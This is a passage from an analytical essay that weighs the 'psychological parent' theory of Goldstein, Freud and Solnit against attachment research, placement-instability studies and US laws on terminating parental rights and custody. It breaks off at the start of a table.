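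The trial became harder to interpret as the children grew up. The researchers had promised not to interfere with later placements, so many children in the comparison group also left the institutions, through adoption, government foster care or a return to their parents. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age twelve, the children had spent between 4 and 100 percent of their lives in an institution. This probably makes family care look less beneficial than it was, because the researchers were increasingly comparing children who had left early with children who had left late. Some children also dropped out, and only 89 of the original 136 took part in the language assessment at about age eighteen that *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* describes. *Interventions that address institutional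 child maltreatment*, a survey of the evidence, assessed six reports from the trial and found some concerns about bias in each.

The trial is good evidence that young children need family care, and that those who have gone without it can recover at least in part. It did not test the effect of moving a child from one family to another, because every child in it began in an institution. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* (2025) notes that some of the foster children left their first foster home because the placement failed or because they went back to their parents. Nobody assigned these moves at random, so the trial could not compare children who changed families with similar children who stayed with one foster family.

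A strict rule of continuity would have wrongly kept the Bucharest children in institutions. Those who moved to foster families lost their familiar caretakers, surroundings and way of life, and they did better than the children who stayed. GFS would not have defended the institutions, since they thought impersonal, routine care could not create a psychological parent. But this means that the value of continuity depends on the care that would continue.

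### Children who keep moving

*A longitudinal study examining the effect of carer-child relationship quality* (2025) reports that 10 percent of children in care in England and 4 percent in Scotland move three or more times within a year.

*A systematic review and meta‐analysis examining the impact of placement instability* (Sparks, Kainth and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of 17,318 children, including 15 studies that followed the children over time. Children with less stable placements had more externalizing difficulties, such as aggression and impulsivity, and more internalizing ones, such as anxiety and low mood. The pooled correlation with instability was 0.14 for both externalizing difficulties (13 studies) and internalizing difficulties (10 studies), so differences in instability statistically account for about 2 percent of the differences in each.

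This is a small effect for something that GFS expected to be so destructive. Sparks and colleagues think it still matters, because many of the estimates adjust for the child's age, sex and earlier problems, and because a small average effect can be serious for the children at greatest risk.

Difficult behavior also both causes instability and results from it. It is the strongest known predictor of an unstable placement. A foster family may give up on a child who hits people, and the move may make the child's behavior worse, so the next family gives up too. Researchers can partly separate the two effects by controlling for the children's initial difficulties. Of the five studies of externalizing difficulties that did this, four still found that instability was associated with worse behavior. Of the four studies of internalizing difficulties that did this, two found an effect, one found none,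 and one found that moves predicted changes in the young people's reports about themselves but not in their carers' reports.

A study of 134 children in Jordan partly avoids this problem. The care centers there moved children at particular times as a matter of policy, so the children's behavior presumably did not cause the moves. The time since a child's last move was linked to internalizing difficulties but not to externalizing ones, which is roughly what one would expect if bad behavior causes many of the moves in other care systems. But the study is small and measured the children only once, so it is weak evidence.

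Most of these studies count moves, so few of them test what GFS claimed. A girl who leaves the foster parents who raised her for five years and a girl who leaves an emergency placement after three weeks have each moved once, but GFS predicted that the first would suffer far more. At least one study also counted temporary and respite placements. A move can also take a child away from her school and the services she uses, as *Developmental outcomes across foster care, adoption, and child welfare services* (2026) points out, so the harm may not come entirely from losing an adult.

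The research does support Goldstein's more cautious remark that the damage grows as a child is moved repeatedly. Forslund and colleagues report that, depending on the country, between a fifth and two-thirds of long-term placements end early. Judges therefore also have a practical reason to hesitate before moving a child to a better home, since there is a good chance the child will have to move again.

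### What attachment researchers tell the courts

Forslund and colleagues wrote their 2021 statement because family courts were relying on attachment theory and often misunderstanding it. They trace part of the confusion to the idea of a single psychological parent. Early attachment researchers usually studied only the parent who stayed at home, which made their work appear to support that idea. They write that most attachment researchers have not held this idea for decades.

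The statement recommends three principles. First, children need familiar caregivers who do not abuse or neglect them. Second, continuity of "good-enough" care has value, even if another home would be better in some respect. Third, children benefit from several attachments, which do not normally interfere with one another, and a secure attachment to one person can partly make up for an insecure attachment to someone else.

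GFS would have welcomed the principle about continuity. A child learns to expect comfort from particular people and cannot easily transfer that expectation to a new adult. The researchers therefore urge "extreme caution" about breaking these ties, and note that their reasoning resembles GFS's preference for the least detrimental alternative. They apply it to a situation that concerned GFS, arguing that when a child has lived in a good foster home since an early age, birth parents should not automatically get the child back just because their ability to provide care has improved slightly.

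The researchers disagree with Goldstein, Freud and Solnit about how to make a necessary change of caregiver. They think the old and new caregivers should share the care for a substantial period, and that the child should stay in touch with the old ones afterward. Unless a child is in imminent danger, they find it difficult to imagine that an abrupt move from one foster home to another could be in the child's interests. *The Good Mother* goes further and argues that adults can deliberately manage separations in ways that help a child mature.

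The statement is stricter about what a court may conclude from a psychologist's assessment of a child. Researchers classify a child's attachment as secure or insecure by watching how the child uses the adult for comfort and as a base for exploring, often during a brief separation and reunion in a laboratory. Securely attached children later score, on average, 0.39 standard deviations higher on social skills than insecurely attached ones. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen securely attached child would be more socially skilled than a randomly chosen insecure one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That difference is useful in research on large groups, but a judge cannot use it to predict how one child will turn out.

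An insecurely attached child may still cling desperately to an adult, so insecure attachment is not the same as weak attachment. Nearly half of all children are insecurely attached, and a court that treated insecurity as a reason for removal would have to consider removing all of these children. Forslund and colleagues call it a mistake to break a child's ties out of concern about insecure attachment, because removal is generally a much greater risk.

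They give similar advice about disorganized attachment, in which a child behaves toward a caregiver in a confused or apprehensive way. About half of maltreated children show this pattern, and some social work academics had recommended treating it as a sign of abuse. But 10 to 15 percent of children in the general population show it too. In a group where one child in twenty had been maltreated, only about one in six of the children with disorganized attachment would have been maltreated. It is easy to misread the older studies of juvenile thieves in the same way, by mistaking the share of troubled children who have a certain history for the risk that the history creates.

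The statement describes a Swedish case in which officials removed twins after a year in a foster home that was meant to be permanent, breaking the children's attachments. They did this solely because the foster parents had scored as "insecure" in an interview about their own attachment styles. The foster parents had done well on every other assessment, and the children seemed to be developing well. The interview's designers had themselves said that it lacked sufficient validation for judging people's capacity to care for children.

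In custody disputes between parents, the researchers advise against dividing a child's time according to which parent the child is more securely attached to. Nobody knows whether children benefit more from time with that parent, and keeping a child away from the other parent can make that relationship less secure. The seventy authors agree that courts should give priority to how a caregiver behaves. They disagree about whether measures of attachment quality can supplement other evidence, and about whether a very young child should spend more time with the most familiar caregiver.

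The statement collects existing evidence and adds expert judgment where there is none. The seventy researchers who agreed on it admit that they do not know how much time a child needs with an adult to keep an attachment going, that researchers have done too little work on divorced families in conflict, and that some of them had exaggerated the implications of their findings in the past. A statement that so many researchers agree on is likely to be cautious, which makes its firm warning against breaking established ties more persuasive.

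### Common experience and the burden of proof

When Anne Goldstein asked her father about critics who rejected the psychoanalytic basis of his work, he said, without defending libido theory, that psychoanalysis and other disciplines had only confirmed what people know from "ordinary common knowledge and common sense." He therefore placed the burden of proof on anyone who claims that it is good, or at least harmless, to take children from their families or to break their ties to the adults who have taken responsibility for them. He added that statistics and empirical studies must overcome common sense.

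This reply protects the conclusion from much of Waters and Noyes's criticism, because a rule based on common experience does not depend on Freud's theory of mental energy. But common experience is not always a reliable guide to what children can bear. Goldstein recalled that hospitals used to stop parents from staying with their young children because the nurses and doctors did not want the intrusion. The staff thought this was common sense, and it took research to show how much it hurt the children. Forslund and colleagues credit Bowlby's early work on separation with helping to change the practice.

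Goldstein's position is more convincing as a rule for deciding under uncertainty. A court that wrongly moves a child may be unable to correct the mistake by moving the child back, since the second move breaks any ties the child has formed since the first. The new placement may also fail. These are good reasons to make the person who wants the move justify it. The same reasoning extends further than GFS took it. A child who loses contact with a visiting father, or with a birth mother who came every week, has also lost an attachment, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to end that contact.

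### Which premises survive

The claim that young children depend on lasting ties to caring adults holds up, as long as it allows for ties to more than one adult. The Bucharest trial provides unusually strong evidence for the claim, and attachment theory does not limit a child to one such adult.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that breaking a child's tie to a psychological parent does serious and lasting harm. Losing an attachment figure distresses young children and is a risk to their development, and repeated moves are associated with somewhat worse mental health. Researchers have rarely studied a single well-managed move from one good home to another on its own, so they have shown neither that it usually does permanent damage nor that it is safe.

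The claim that separation itself causes the harm has the weakest support. Rutter's comparison of death and divorce counts against it, as do his findings about familiar substitute care. Conflict beforehand, the quality of care afterward and the chance to keep old relationships all affect the outcome.

A strong presumption remains against moving a child out of a good-enough home, as does a duty to make any necessary move gradually and preserve the child's other ties. In many cases this leads to the same decision as GFS's argument. The nine-year-old whose unknown father appeared would still stay with his foster parents, since moving him would separate him from every adult he relies on. But the plan can differ for a four-year-old girl who has spent two years in foster care and seen her mother every week. She may be attached to both women, so a court could return her to her mother over several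 months and let her keep seeing the foster mother.

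## The child's sense of time and the end of parents' rights

GFS would probably not have sent that four-year-old girl back to her mother. Under the guidelines in their 1979 book, a court could presume after two years with the same foster parents that her main ties were now to them, and at her age the mother's weekly visits could not overturn the presumption. Reformers and legislators later wrote their own time limits, usually without GFS's conditions. Critics object that such limits punish parents for delays they did not cause, and that some of these parents should never have lost their children.

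### Why the same delay is longer for a younger child

GFS thought that a small child, unlike an adult waiting for a court date, does not know how long a month is and cannot picture the end of the wait. In a passage that *The Good Mother* quotes, they wrote that children bear frustration badly and have "an intense sensitivity to the length of separations." A stay in foster care that a social worker regards as brief may seem to a two-year-old like the permanent loss of her mother.

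In *Interview with Joseph Goldstein*, Anne Goldstein asks her father how a child knows that a placement is temporary. He answers that it depends on the child's age. An infant does not know, but adults can help a toddler or a school-age child understand. An older child who has had a long relationship with her parents can expect to go home, or at least hope to. A child who has spent only a short time with them has little to sustain that hope, so she will treat her caregivers as her family sooner.

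This reasoning combines two claims. The first is that waiting hurts a young child. This is a reason to avoid delay whoever causes it, including an agency that takes months to arrange services or a court with a crowded calendar, and it favors a quick return home as much as a quick adoption. The second is that the child forms new ties during the wait. This counts only against the parents, since every month strengthens the foster family's position.

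The length of a separation is a crude measure of what a child goes through. Davis describes a study in which researchers took toddlers into their own homes for ten to twenty-seven days while the children were apart from their mothers. The researchers did not see the acute grief that appeared in toddlers who spent similar periods in institutions, though they worried about less visible effects that might appear later.

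### From no periods to fixed periods

In the 1973 book, Goldstein and his co-authors told courts to respect the child's sense of time but gave no figures. Goldstein said this was deliberate, because they thought it better to decide case by case how long a separation each child could tolerate. They changed their minds because many of the people doing this work were badly prepared and had far too many cases. By 1979 they had concluded that these workers would do more harm using their own judgment than following fixed periods.

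According to Taub, GFS held that a court should no longer presume that a child's ties to its absent parents were the more significant ones once the child had spent long enough in the direct and continuous care of the same adults. The period was one year for a child under three and two years for a child of three to five. GFS allowed a closer inquiry for children over five who had lived with their parents for at least three years before the placement, because strong ties to the parents might have survived.

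Goldstein thought these periods were much longer than it takes for an old tie to break or a new one to form. GFS made them long to protect parents, out of concern for people "disadvantaged by the administration of law in every area," and Goldstein admitted that this compromised their own preference for erring on the child's side. The cutoff at age three is also arbitrary for children near it. A child just under three and one just over three have much the same grasp of time, but the older child's parents get twice as long. GFS accepted this in order to limit discretion.

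The period that matters is the time the child has spent with her new caretakers. Taub points out that GFS did not treat the length of the separation from the parents as the critical factor. A child who has been away from home for two years but has lived in five foster homes has no long-time caretaker, so nobody has acquired a claim to keep her on this ground.

### Model statutes and federal law

Taub lists ten model statutes on ending parental rights that scholars and official bodies drafted between 1975 and 1981. Nine set a time limit, usually six months or a year, and five of the nine gave parents of older children longer. The Institute of Judicial Administration and the American Bar Association proposed six months for children under three in their 1977 joint draft, then two years in the final 1981 version. This change suggests that the figures were not based on any measurement of children's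 tolerance for delay.

Most of these limits were shorter than GFS's but more flexible, since parents could defeat a termination by showing that they and the child were still close, whatever the child's age. The drafters counted the months the child had been out of the home, whether or not the child had settled with anyone.

Congress addressed long foster care stays in the Adoption Assistance and Child Welfare Act of 1980. To receive federal foster care money, states had to make reasonable efforts to keep families together or reunite them, review each child's case every six months, and hold a hearing on the child's future within eighteen months. The act set no deadline for states to seek to end parents' rights.

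The Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997 brought the permanency hearing forward to twelve months after the child enters foster care. At that hearing, according to the statutory text in OpenJurist's *42 USC 675*, the court or another approved body decides whether the child will go home, be placed for adoption after a petition to end the parents' rights, or have a legal guardian. The act also requires the state to file such a petition once a child has been in foster care for fifteen of the most recent twenty-two months. A judge must still find that the case meets the state's legal grounds before ending the parents' rights, though news reports sometimes describe the requirement as a duty to terminate.

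The act has three exceptions. The state need not file if the child is living with a relative, if the state has documented a compelling reason why filing would not be in the child's best interests, or if it has not provided the services the family needed for the child's safe return. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which runs the federal program, says that a state that relies on an exception when a child reaches fifteen months in foster care does not have to apply the rule to that child again.

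GFS influenced this law only indirectly. Davis writes that two large American studies of children in foster care spurred the movement for permanent homes, and GFS supplied much of its vocabulary. The federal rule also leaves out the child's age and who has been looking after the child, both of which mattered to GFS. A newborn and a fifteen-year-old reach the limit after the same number of months.

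Suppose a baby enters foster care at ten months, lives with one family for eight months and then moves to another. On GFS's count, the second family has no claim until the baby has been there a year, twenty months after the removal. The federal clock starts at most sixty days after removal, so the state must file to end the parents' rights when the baby has been away for fifteen to seventeen months and has lived with the second family for seven to nine. The state may therefore have to file before the child has what GFS would call a new psychological parent. Separate stays in care can also count toward the federal total. ACF's *Reviewer Brief — Calculating 15 Out of 22 Months* (2022) explains the calculation to the officials who check states' compliance.

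### How the limits stand in 2025 and 2026

The fifteen-month rule remains in force. ProPublica's *The “Death Penalty” of Child Welfare*, an analysis of federal records with NBC News, reports that the parents of about 327,000 children lost their rights between 2015 and 2019. In a fifth of those cases it took less than a year. The median time from a child's first removal to the loss of both parents' rights was 1.6 years nationally, 2.6 years in New York and eleven months in West Virginia. One West Virginia couple lost their two daughters in five months over drug use and truancy, and the court refused them a final visit.

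Eleven months can be shorter than the federal fifteen because the federal limit sets only the latest date by which a state must file to end parents' rights. It does not guarantee parents any minimum time to recover from an addiction, find housing or leave a violent partner. Fershee (2014), in *The Parent Trap*, argues that the 1997 act gives states every incentive to rush to end parents' rights, even where there is no evidence that the parent ever abused the child. The act also created bonus payments for states that increased their adoptions, but no matching bonus for sending children home.

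Some members of Congress have tried to loosen the rule. Karen Bass, then a representative from California, introduced a bill that would have removed nearly all the federal deadlines. United for Impact's *Congress considers bill to limit termination of parental rights* reports the complaint behind it, that the deadlines worsen racial disparities and shut out parents who are struggling with addiction, domestic violence, illness or poverty. Sydney Kamlager-Dove reintroduced the bill in March 2024. Voice for Adoption's *Bill Substantially Repealing ASFA’s TPR Requirements Reintroduced* explains that changing "must" to "may" would have let each state decide whether to file petitions to end parents' rights. Voice for Adoption expected no Republican support and no progress that year, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

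The executive branch has mostly worked through advice. A memorandum from ACYF (2021), a part of ACF, urged states to review each child's case thoroughly and use the exceptions. In February 2026, ACF withdrew 35,781 pages of guidance, 74 percent of the total (ACF, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The two exceptions the memorandum discusses are in the statute, so they remain in force even if the memorandum was withdrawn. ACF also warned states that year against removing children for reasons that do not amount to abuse or neglect, which would keep some families from ever facing the time limit.

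There is also pressure for shorter limits. The Center for Children (2026), a campaign group, is promoting measures to shorten court timelines, speed up permanent placement when a parent's drug abuse persists, and move infants in care to permanent homes within one year. The last measure would restore the link between time limits and the child's age, which federal law leaves out.

Concern for the child's time can lead to limits on courts as well as parents, as in a Utah bill summarized by the Better Utah Institute. The bill would require judges to schedule important hearings well before their deadlines and appeals courts to give child welfare cases priority. It would also cut a parent's second extension of services from ninety days to sixty. The court measures would speed up a child's return home as readily as an adoption, but the shorter extension can only hurt the parents' chances of getting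 the child back.

### When the removal was wrong

GFS's rule has a problem whatever period is chosen. Time in foster care gives the foster family a claim to the child, even if the state should not have taken the child away. Martin Guggenheim, a New York University law professor who had litigated major termination cases, objected in a paper from the 1983 conference, *The Political and Legal Implications of the Psychological Parenting Theory* (1984), that "time is always on the side of the current caretaker." He thought the theory gave agencies an unintended incentive to keep children longer. He wrote that some child care workers with a low opinion of the parents were already prolonging placements on purpose.

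He compared two mothers who fall ill. A wealthy single mother who needs a long convalescence hires a governess and dismisses her after recovering. No official learns of it, and nobody thinks the mother has to regain custody, since she never gave it up. A poor mother may have to hand her child to the state. If her recovery takes a year and her child is two, the GFS guidelines create a presumption that the child now belongs with the foster family. The wealthy mother does not face this risk, although her child has spent just as long in someone else's care.

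Goldstein thought fault was irrelevant. He would leave the child where she was, because sending her back would be "inflicting yet another wrong on the child," and perhaps let the parents sue the state. He had said the same of children taken because their parents were poor. Someone would be badly hurt whatever the court decided, and he would rather it were an adult than a child still growing up in a place that had become her home.

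This argument is persuasive for a single child whose case is already before a judge, but weaker as a policy. If courts always leave a wrongly removed child in place, the agency never has to undo its mistake, and other children are less protected from wrongful removal. Damages could deter agencies, but the presumption in favor of the foster family took effect without them. Goldstein raised them only as a possibility and did not explain how a destitute parent would bring such a case years later.

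In a New Jersey case, the state's psychological expert testified that a kidnapped child who had grown attached to the man who took her might do better to stay with him than to go home. *Ties That Bind* (Goldhill, 1996) quotes the appeals court's astonishment at this testimony. But if fault is irrelevant, the expert was being consistent. The obvious objection is that nobody should gain a child by stealing one, since that would encourage others, but this objection concerns other children and applies equally to an agency that takes a child without good cause.

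### Putting the parents first

Goldstein had conceded that a society could return children anyway to protect poor or minority parents, if it did not claim to be acting for the child's sake. His daughter had prompted this concession by raising the example of the Netherlands, which decided after the Second World War to return Jewish children to their original families.

The concession makes much of the dispute one about values. An opponent of GFS can argue that the parents' rights, or the survival of a threatened community, justify the harm of returning a child, without proving that the return will be good for that child. Goldstein's condition of honesty also applies to the other side, so a court that ends a mother's rights because her caseworker never arranged the visits should not describe the result as simply serving the child's best interests.

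Guggenheim based his argument on rights. Before a separation, the law presumes that parents are fit, and the state needs a compelling reason to interfere. Once a child is in state care, he wrote, many professionals ask instead what would be best for the child, a test any parent can fail if the foster home is good enough. He blamed the psychological parent theory for much of this shift and wanted the state to stay as restrained as it was before the separation. He thought courts should end parents' rights only when there is "well-nigh universal agreement" that this is the right remedy. Taub understood him to want children returned to their parents even after long periods in care.

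In his own paper he is more hesitant about returning children to their parents. He asks whether the state should give back every child on demand, regardless of how many years have passed or what relationships the child has formed, and he admits that minimal intervention is harder to define after a separation than before it. His firm conclusion is about terminating parental rights, which is a separate decision from returning the child, because a court can leave a child with her foster parents and still preserve her mother's legal status and contact.

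Guggenheim's standard would come close to abolishing involuntary termination. He jokes that ten experts on child rearing may give ten or eleven answers, so near-universal agreement will be rare outside the most extreme cases. He accepts this because he thinks ending parents' rights is much riskier than not ending them, though he offers no evidence for the comparison. His historical argument is better. From the 1930s to the 1960s, most experts told adoptive parents to hide the adoption from the child, advice the profession later repudiated. He expected it to repudiate the psychological parent theory too. The example doesn't show which current theory is mistaken, but it is a good reason to prefer decisions that a court can reverse, and termination followed by adoption is among the hardest to reverse.

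Goldhill describes a compromise that New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted in 1992. In two cases, the state wanted to end the rights of fit parents because their children had become attached to foster parents. The court allowed termination on that ground only with proof that separation from the foster parents would cause "serious and enduring emotional or psychological harm." It also required an evaluation of the child's ties to the original family, and said that every party should be able to call its own psychological expert. After the fuller inquiry, the children in one of the cases went back to their mother.

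This rule is better than a fixed period for a parent whose child was wrongly taken, because months in care alone no longer decide the case. It also brings back the uncertain psychological judgments that GFS's fixed periods were meant to avoid, and the evidence on separation leaves experts plenty of room to disagree about how serious and enduring the harm will be. Still, the rule puts the burden on the state, which caused the separation in these cases.

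### Whose children

Most of the families affected are poor. Guggenheim cites statewide studies from the 1970s that found at least 80 to 90 percent of families with children in foster care lived below the poverty line. According to Goldhill, 1,280 children in New Jersey had been in foster care for four years or more in 1992–93. Of these, 80 percent were children of color and 72 percent were African American.

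A study cited by ProPublica found that one American child in a hundred loses the legal tie to both parents through the child welfare system before turning eighteen, that Black and Native American children are overrepresented among them, and that the risk roughly doubled between 2000 and 2016. ProPublica also reports that only 15 percent of the children whose parents lost their rights between 2015 and 2019 had entered care because of concerns about physical or sexual abuse. Most of the families came to the system's attention because of neglect, a broad category closely linked to poverty and drug use. Neglect can include very serious harm, so the other 85 percent were not necessarily safe at home.

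Opponents had connected GFS's theory with race and poverty almost from the start. In the mid-1970s, the New York Coalition for Families, a group of professionals in child welfare, social work and law, issued a statement whose title accused the first book of helping to legitimize "the destruction of poor Black and Hispanic families." The Coalition described a system that offered parents in distress foster care instead of help. It said that agencies' income depended on keeping as many children in care as possible. According to the Coalition, agencies sent children from New York City to rural and suburban homes that their parents could not afford to visit, chose foster families of a different ethnic background, and told the children that the foster mother was their new "mommy." The idea of the psychological parent, the Coalition wrote, then relieved social workers of any guilt about taking other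 people's children.

The statement is a polemic, as the Coalition said the book was, and it contains no figures. But it explains how the theory could do harm even when quoted accurately. An agency that makes visits difficult weakens the child's tie to the parents, and can then cite the weak tie as a reason not to return the child. Goldstein objected to the same practices, and wanted foster homes close enough for frequent visits, with foster parents whose background was similar to that of the child's family. The two sides disagreed about what to do with a child after an agency had ignored this advice.

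Anne Goldstein made the strongest version of the racial and class objection to her father's guidelines. She argued that courts seemed to follow them when ending the rights of poor and minority parents, but to ignore them in divorces among the better off. Goldhill agrees that the theory never took root in divorce cases. The guidelines may therefore have been an experiment on the poor.

Goldstein replied that the experiment had begun long before the guidelines, with social workers who intervened in families because they saw "dirty laundry and dirty dishes" in the home. GFS wanted to stop this by allowing intervention on far narrower grounds. Goldstein said that the state's first priority should be to give families the minimum of money, food and shelter they need to stay together. Asked elsewhere whether he regretted a book that people could misuse, he compared it to a paring knife, which its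 inventor is right to offer even though someone may use it to stab another person.

Davis's experience supports part of this defense. She found that courts and agencies had accepted what GFS said about children already in care but disregarded their advice against removing children lightly. She wrote that she was criticizing systems built on "selective acceptance" of their work. No state had tried the whole proposal, so nobody could know how it would perform. GFS therefore do not deserve all the blame for the rise in terminations.

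The paring knife is a poor comparison, though, because GFS were proposing rules for particular officials whose habits they knew. They had introduced fixed periods in 1979 because the existing workforce could not handle discretion. By the same reasoning, they should have expected officials to adopt the part of the proposal that speeds up cases and skip the part that requires spending money on poor families. They could have made the foster family's claim conditional on the state having offered real help and regular visits. The failure-of-services exception in the 1997 act is a modest version of that condition.

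Alstott and colleagues try to repair the omission by making support part of the psychological parent principle. In their version, lawmakers must provide families with material resources and regulate working conditions so that parents have time with their children, and officials are then restrained from breaking the ties that result. This answers the complaint about poverty better than GFS did, but a court deciding a case cannot supply the housing or income that a mother needed a year earlier.

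Other reformers have focused on preventing removals. In 2021, Washington State's legislature passed the Keeping Families Together Act to safely reduce the number of children in foster care and to reduce racial disproportion. Gilmour (2026) reports in *Foster care in Washington* that, five years later, some advocates say the act is endangering children. Fewer removals would spare more families from wrongful removal, but a child who is mistakenly left at home can die.

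### Children freed for adoption and never adopted

Ending parents' rights makes sense as a way of giving the child new parents, but adoption is a separate step and may not follow. Until someone adopts the child, the child has no legal parent. Lawyers call such children legal orphans.

Davis found that termination cases in New York rose from 92 in 1967–68 to 857 in 1977 and 1,719 in 1980. State law called for action to free a child for adoption after a year or more in foster care without satisfactory progress toward a return home. Courts increasingly ended parents' rights whether or not anyone who had been caring for the child wished to adopt.

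Guggenheim's study of two states, which she draws on in *The Good Mother*, later confirmed the result she feared. In Michigan, the number of children whose parents had lost their rights and who had not been adopted rose from roughly 1,700 in 1986 to 3,030 in 1992. In New York, it rose from 648 in 1987 to 2,383 in 1991. Some of these children were presumably adopted later, so the totals overstate the number who never found a family. But the number of children available for adoption was growing faster than the number of adoptions, and the backlog grew faster still.

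Davis describes a study of twenty-nine children freed for adoption. Twelve were successfully adopted, ten never entered an adoptive home, and nine had placements that broke down. The counts exceed twenty-nine, probably because some children had a failed placement before a successful one. Adoption was more likely to succeed when the parents had consented and when the child already knew the adoptive home. The researcher concluded that ending rights against the parents' will "seemed to create more serious problems for the children than it solved," including grief, anxiety and divided loyalties. A sample this small cannot establish much alone, but earlier research had found that most children over six who were freed for adoption went through at least one failed adoptive placement.

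Davis looked for evidence that children benefit from losing the legal tie to their parents even if no adoption follows, and found none. The Oregon Project, a large study of children in foster care, found that whether a placement was legally permanent made very little difference to how well a child was doing, but whether the people concerned saw the home as permanent did matter. In a study of older foster children who were among the least likely to return home, 56 percent did not want to be adopted, and the reason they gave most often was that they wanted to keep a tie to their biological family.

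GFS would have objected to most of these terminations. They wrote that a child must not become the victim of a policy that "favors adoption for adoption's sake," and they proposed "care with tenure," under which long-term foster parents who could not adopt would keep the child securely. A state that followed them would end a parent's rights only once it had found an adult who wanted to keep the child. Agencies have a practical reason to act earlier, since some couples will not commit to a child whose parents may still win her back. The 1997 act requires states to look for an adoptive family while they file the petition, but not to have found one.

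## One parent in charge and no right to visit

A mother whose rights a court has terminated normally has no claim to see her child again. GFS wanted the same to be true of a divorced parent who lost custody, even one who had done nothing wrong. Under this rule, called exclusivity, the parent with custody decides whether the other may visit. Erickstad (1978), writing for North Dakota's Supreme Court in *Gardebring v. Rizzo*, quotes the 1973 book's rule that the other parent "should have no legally enforceable right to visit the child." The book's model statute would also have made custody decisions final, so the losing parent could not return to court when circumstances changed.

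*Child's Point of View*, TIME's report on the book, noted that most people thought it obvious that one parent should get the child and the other should have the right to visit. Taub writes that GFS applied exclusivity to foster families as well as divorced parents. Since Goldstein also wanted foster parents to maintain a child's ties to its first family during a temporary placement, the rule presumably applies only once the placement becomes permanent.

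### The case for a single decision-maker

GFS's first reason was the strain on the child's loyalties. They thought children had difficulty benefiting from two psychological parents who are "not in positive contact with each other." *Child Custody Disputes and the Beyond the Best Interests Paradigm* (Batt, 1992), a long critique of the book, quotes this passage. According to Taub, they also feared that the conflict could destroy the child's relationship with both parents.

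Solnit applied this reasoning as an expert witness in a New York case, *Pierce v. Yerkovich* (Elwyn, 1974). A five-year-old girl had lived with her unmarried parents until she was nearly three. Her mother let the father visit for about a year after they separated, then stopped almost all contact and married someone else. Solnit examined the girl twice and found her anxious. He thought she was afraid of losing her family rather than afraid of her father. He also thought continued visits would keep her in the middle of a conflict that endangered her ability to relate to other people. He recommended that the mother and stepfather decide whom she saw, just as they decided what medicine she took and what school she attended.

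That recommendation also reflects the second reason, the child's need for an adult who is clearly in charge. According to Taub, GFS thought a young child has to see its parent as all-powerful to develop properly. In *Interview with Joseph Goldstein*, Goldstein said that an order forcing visits on the custodial parent undermines "the little bit of strength" a child can draw from the placement. The child learns that the person looking after her cannot make decisions about her.

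GFS also doubted that courts could produce good relationships by ordering people to meet. Goldstein said, "You cannot force meaningful visits." Batt explains that GFS expected any condition a judge attached to custody, such as a visiting schedule, to give the parents something to reopen, leaving the child's home uncertain while they argued.

His last reason was that courts enforce visits against only one parent. A mother who refuses to hand over the child on Saturday disobeys the court, but nobody holds a father in contempt for failing to come. Goldstein described a child who is dressed and ready, as the court directed, and waiting at the door for a parent who never arrives. The custodial parent then has to deal with the disappointment, and the child is worse off each time. He added that some parents who had fought hard for access soon tired of using it, just when the other parent had become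 anxious for the visits to happen.

A court can reduce this asymmetry without giving the custodial parent a veto over visits. In *Seneca v. Seneca*, a New York judge ordered Saturday visits for a father and required him to say 48 hours ahead whether he would come (Weiner, 1978). A judge can also cut back visits that a parent keeps missing.

Exclusivity applies only when parents cannot agree. Goldstein said he favored joint custody, and continued contact with parents who had lost their rights, "if everybody wants to cooperate." GFS also did not want courts to prohibit visits, and the custodial parent could allow them at any time. Goldstein imagined a custodial parent who, a year after the custody decision, wanted more than anything for the other parent to show an interest in the child. When his daughter suggested that a child might do better to know an unreliable father than to have none,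 he said a parent could legitimately hold that opinion but the state should not impose it on everyone.

### Ties to two parents

GFS accept, in their sentence about "positive contact", that a child can have two psychological parents. They claim that the second relationship does the child little good when the parents are hostile to each other. They also make a broader claim, again drawn from psychoanalysis, that a visiting parent has little chance of becoming someone the child loves and trusts.

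Research on children with several attachments contradicts the broader claim. According to Forslund and colleagues, in cultures where extended families live together, ties to other relatives can partly make up for a child's difficulties with a depressed mother. Long-term studies found that a father's sensitivity benefited his child's development even in traditional families, where fathers did a small or moderate share of the care.

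They also report that when a young child has little contact with the parent who has moved out, there is usually little or no contact later. This is a problem for Goldstein's hope that the custodial parent might relent after a year, because a child who was two when the visits stopped may have no relationship left to resume.

Courts have worried especially about nights away from the main home. Forslund and colleagues trace much of this worry to an early study that people read as showing that overnight visits made children less securely attached to the parent they lived with. But the study found no statistically significant difference, and conflict between the parents predicted insecurity better than overnight visits did. Most later research has found no harm to attachment. Insecure attachment to mothers was common among children who slept in communal houses on Israeli kibbutzim, but those children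 were watched over at night by women they did not know, whereas a child staying with her father has a familiar adult to turn to.

There is too little evidence for exact rules about age. The seventy people who wrote the statement share the hypothesis that overnight stays should cause no problems from preschool age onward if both parents regularly cared for the child before they separated. They expect an infant or toddler who hardly knows one parent to need a gradual introduction to that parent.

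The narrower claim about hostile parents is much stronger. Forslund and colleagues link conflict after divorce to a range of problems in children, including less secure attachment. Hostility can make people worse parents and less able to let the other parent provide care. Buchanan (2008), in *A Psychological Perspective*, treats the quality of family relationships, along with money, as the most important predictor of how children do after a divorce. Frequent visits do not guarantee good relationships, and a bitter dispute over the schedule can damage them.

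But this does not show that ending the visits helps. A girl whose parents hate each other may be relieved when the handovers stop, but she also loses a parent she is attached to. Whether she is better off depends on how bad the conflict is, how much the lost parent meant to her, and whether the custodial parent still speaks to her with hostility about the other. No state tried the rule, so researchers have not been able to compare children raised under it with children whose parents had ordinary visiting rights.

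### Why shared care looks so good

Under joint physical custody, a child spends a substantial part of the time living with each parent. *Divorce in clinical practice* (1981), an article for family doctors, described this as a recent experiment whose effects on children nobody had systematically studied, and named GFS's book as a major source of criticism of it. Researchers have since found that joint physical custody is associated with more lasting relationships between children and the parent they would otherwise only visit, and many studies have found other benefits. But Forslund and colleagues warn that most of the favorable research covers families with little conflict, older children and better-off parents.

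Parents who get along are more likely to choose shared care, and their children would probably do better under any arrangement. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 1,000 couples with one child each divorce, 300 on good terms and 700 on bad terms. Sixty percent of the friendly couples choose shared care, but only 10 percent of the hostile ones do. Whatever the living arrangement, 10 percent of the friendly couples' children and 30 percent of the hostile couples' children have serious behavior problems.

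| | Children | Children with problems | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
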